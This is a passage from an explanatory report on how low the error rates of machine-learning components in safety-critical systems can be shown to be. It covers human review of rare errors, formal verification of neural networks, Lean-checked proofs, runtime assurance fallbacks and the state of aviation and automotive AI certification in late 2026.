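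The error rate also depends on what happens after the checker rejects an answer. If the model retries until an answer is accepted, the checker will eventually let through a wrong answer to any question the model always gets wrong. If such questions make up 1 percent of the total, and the checker misses each wrong answer independently with a probability of one in 2,900, a limit of five attempts lets through about 17 errors per million questions. It is safer to pass the case to a person after the first rejection.

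Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying the proposed factors takes a moment and reveals whether their product is wrong. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), applies similar reasoning to the AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on them without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

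### Human review of rare errors

People are the most common checkers, and they miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

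People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and haste may explain some of this effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last response. But the effect also appears in professionals doing their usual work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to a clinic's normal workload, in which cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of them. In a laboratory session in which half the cases were cancers, radiologists missed 12 percent of the same set.

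Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves. If they behave like Wolfe's volunteers, cutting the model's error rate from 10 to 1 percent lowers the number of errors they miss from 16,000 to 3,000 per million, a fivefold reduction instead of a tenfold one.

Review works better when combined with abstention. In the earlier example, the classifier refused a tenth of its cases, and these contained 9,500 of its 10,000 errors. About one in ten of the refused cases is therefore an error, and a person who reviews only those cases would, at the volunteers' rate, miss 16 percent of the errors, or 1,520. Adding the 500 confident errors that nobody reviews brings the total to about 2,000 per million. This is fewer than the 3,000 left after reviewing everything, with a tenth of the work, but still about 600 times the six-sigma limit.

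As a partial remedy, airport security services insert images of fictional weapons among the X-rays of real bags. This keeps screeners used to finding weapons and measures how often they miss them. A developer could plant known errors among a model's outputs in the same way. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

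### Proofs about neural networks

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a given range, which testing cannot do. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its table of recommended manoeuvres took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers on board, so engineers compressed it into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions.

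Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a program called Reluplex to prove statements about these networks. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on a positive number unchanged (on) or turns a negative one into zero (off). If we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Reluplex avoids trying them all by splitting the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only when it has to.

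It proved, for instance, that the networks it checked never advise that the way is clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. Some of the other checks ran out of time, and some found inputs for which a desired property failed.

A completed proof has no sampling error, but it covers only the properties someone has written down and assumes that the five numbers are correct.

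Verification methods do not yet scale to the networks that recognise pedestrians. The National Academies report that the leading methods in an annual verification competition work on collections of small images, such as handwritten digits, and are orders of magnitude short of handling current perception models. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of case splits. The Academies consider it infeasible to get meaningful guarantees from existing methods for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models.

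Formal verification also requires a precise statement of what to prove, and no one can specify what a car looks like. More computing power would not solve this problem. Researchers mostly prove instead that small changes to individual pixels don't change a network's answer, which doesn't cover the effects of rain or fog. One proposal is to train a second model to generate such effects and then verify the network on everything that model can produce. The proof would apply to real weather only as far as the generated effects match it.

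Bensalem and colleagues suggest attempting a formal proof only after a deliberate search for failures has found none. They also suggest estimating reliability statistically from data recorded in use, because the proofs don't scale and the developer can't foresee every condition.

### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, people can state exactly what they want to prove, and a computer can check the finished proof without examining the model that wrote it. In Lean, a widely used system for this, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Even if the model fails 999 times out of 1,000, the proof that passes is no less sound. People also don't have to test the kernel on thousands of sample errors to measure how often it misses errors, as they would with a learned checker.

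In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the results without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Readers can trust the results with Lean proofs without knowing how often the model makes mistakes, but to trust the others they need to know that rate or find a mathematician to check them.

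The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the one the mathematician had in mind. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that looks familiar can therefore mean something unexpected. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

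Experience with conventional software suggests that errors survive in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover and in the assumptions it relies on. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, came with a machine-checked proof of its central parts, and in six processor-years of testing they found no wrong translations in those parts. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts outside the proof and in its description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number.

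The same approach could make AI-written software very reliable wherever engineers can write an exact specification, but they can't write one for tasks such as diagnosing sepsis or recognising a pedestrian.

### Restricted conditions and conventional fallbacks

Safety engineers usually narrow a system's operating conditions until it is safe enough, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, draws this contrast in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). Fellow committee member Thomas Dietterich adds that a system should detect when it is likely to make a mistake and switch to a more reliable backup.

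In aviation, engineers call this runtime assurance. Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, with a simple, well-understood one as a backup. A monitor rejects any command that would put the aircraft in a state from which the backup could not recover it, and then switches control to the backup. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which backed up its new flight-control software with a controller based on the older 747's.

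Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that works in a similar way but guards against pilot error. It calculates the last moment at which an automatic pull-up would still clear the ground, and takes over then. It has saved more than ten pilots. Waiting until the last moment limits unnecessary takeovers, which might lead pilots to switch the system off.

The hazard rate is the rate of unsafe commands multiplied by the probability that the safeguard fails to stop one, the same formula used for a safety function in a chemical plant. If a learned controller issues an unsafe command once in 100,000 hours, and the safeguard fails once in 10,000 demands, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Testers could establish the first figure with 300,000 hours of operation without an unsafe command and the second with 30,000 demands without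 a failure. Testing the combination directly would take 3 billion hours. Pairing a controller with a safeguard is probably the most promising route to very low failure rates for physical systems, but the multiplication is valid only if the safeguard doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the controller.

That condition is easier to meet for aircraft than for cars. An aircraft's monitor can use satellite positioning and a terrain map, but a car's emergency brake has to detect pedestrians. If it relies on the same camera network as the main controller, it will miss the same pedestrians. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives it a partly independent view.

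The monitor must also detect when the system has left its approved conditions. The National Academies describe a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, and a light sensor can confirm that it is daylight, but the car may need a learned vision model to detect fog, and that model will make errors too. A detector strict enough to catch nearly every departure will also raise false alarms, which force the car to stop or hand over control unnecessarily.

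A safe fallback isn't always available. A car can often slow down, which gives its cameras more time and a closer view, and the Academies recommend slowing down for any object the system can't identify. But stopping can cause harm, as when Waymo's cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

### The National Academies' proposals

The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives too little weight to rare events. They propose that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each based on the harm an error could cause. A separate team would collect the test data, so that situations the developers overlooked aren't also missing from the test.

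Testing each scenario separately would prevent good results on common inputs from hiding bad results on rare ones, but it would require much more testing. Establishing six sigma in each of 100 scenarios would take 88 million error-free cases instead of 881,000, although developers could accept higher error rates where mistakes do little harm. The list of scenarios can also be incomplete, and the Academies acknowledge that a self-driving car's surroundings are much harder to list than a warehouse robot's.

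The study is a research agenda that lists ten gaps for researchers to fill. It makes a good case that present methods don't support claims of 10⁻⁹, but it gives no evidence that the proposed methods would.

### Certification rules in late 2026

Aviation regulators have so far kept learned components out of the functions with the strictest targets. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the rules from the point of view of three manufacturers. Aircraft software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for those whose failure would have minor effects. Levels A and B correspond to the FAA's two strictest limits, about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning (ED-324 or ARP6983), and its first edition will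 cover only levels C and D. The drafting group, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B, and EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels.

Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program's code, but this measure of thoroughness does not work for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

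The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins had to document the network's operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA is concerned that the joint standard concentrates too heavily on the development process and not enough on the finished model. The concern seems justified, because a careful process doesn't show that a model has a particular error rate.

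EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs. Such a limit may be practical for a small network like Collins's. For large networks, the classical worst-case formulas give limits that are too loose to be much use.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) describes properties of AI systems that car makers can use to argue for the "absence of unreasonable risk", a broader aim than a numerical error rate. For industry in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The second arrangement closely resembles runtime assurance.

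Most of the newer documents are still drafts. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish their standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives a target of 31 December. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a second proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation.

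| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Learned components in aviation, levels C and D | Draft, about six months late |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March; responses still pending in September |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operation with little or no human involvement | Comments closed in August |
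| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published; marked for revision in February |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | Examples of AI in safety functions | Draft; comments closed in April |

The European Union's AI Act will apply to AI safety components in many products from 2 August 2028. But for cars and aircraft, the Act relies mainly on each industry's own legislation to introduce the requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Aircraft makers will therefore depend largely on EASA's rules, which don't yet offer a way to certify a learned component for the most critical functions.
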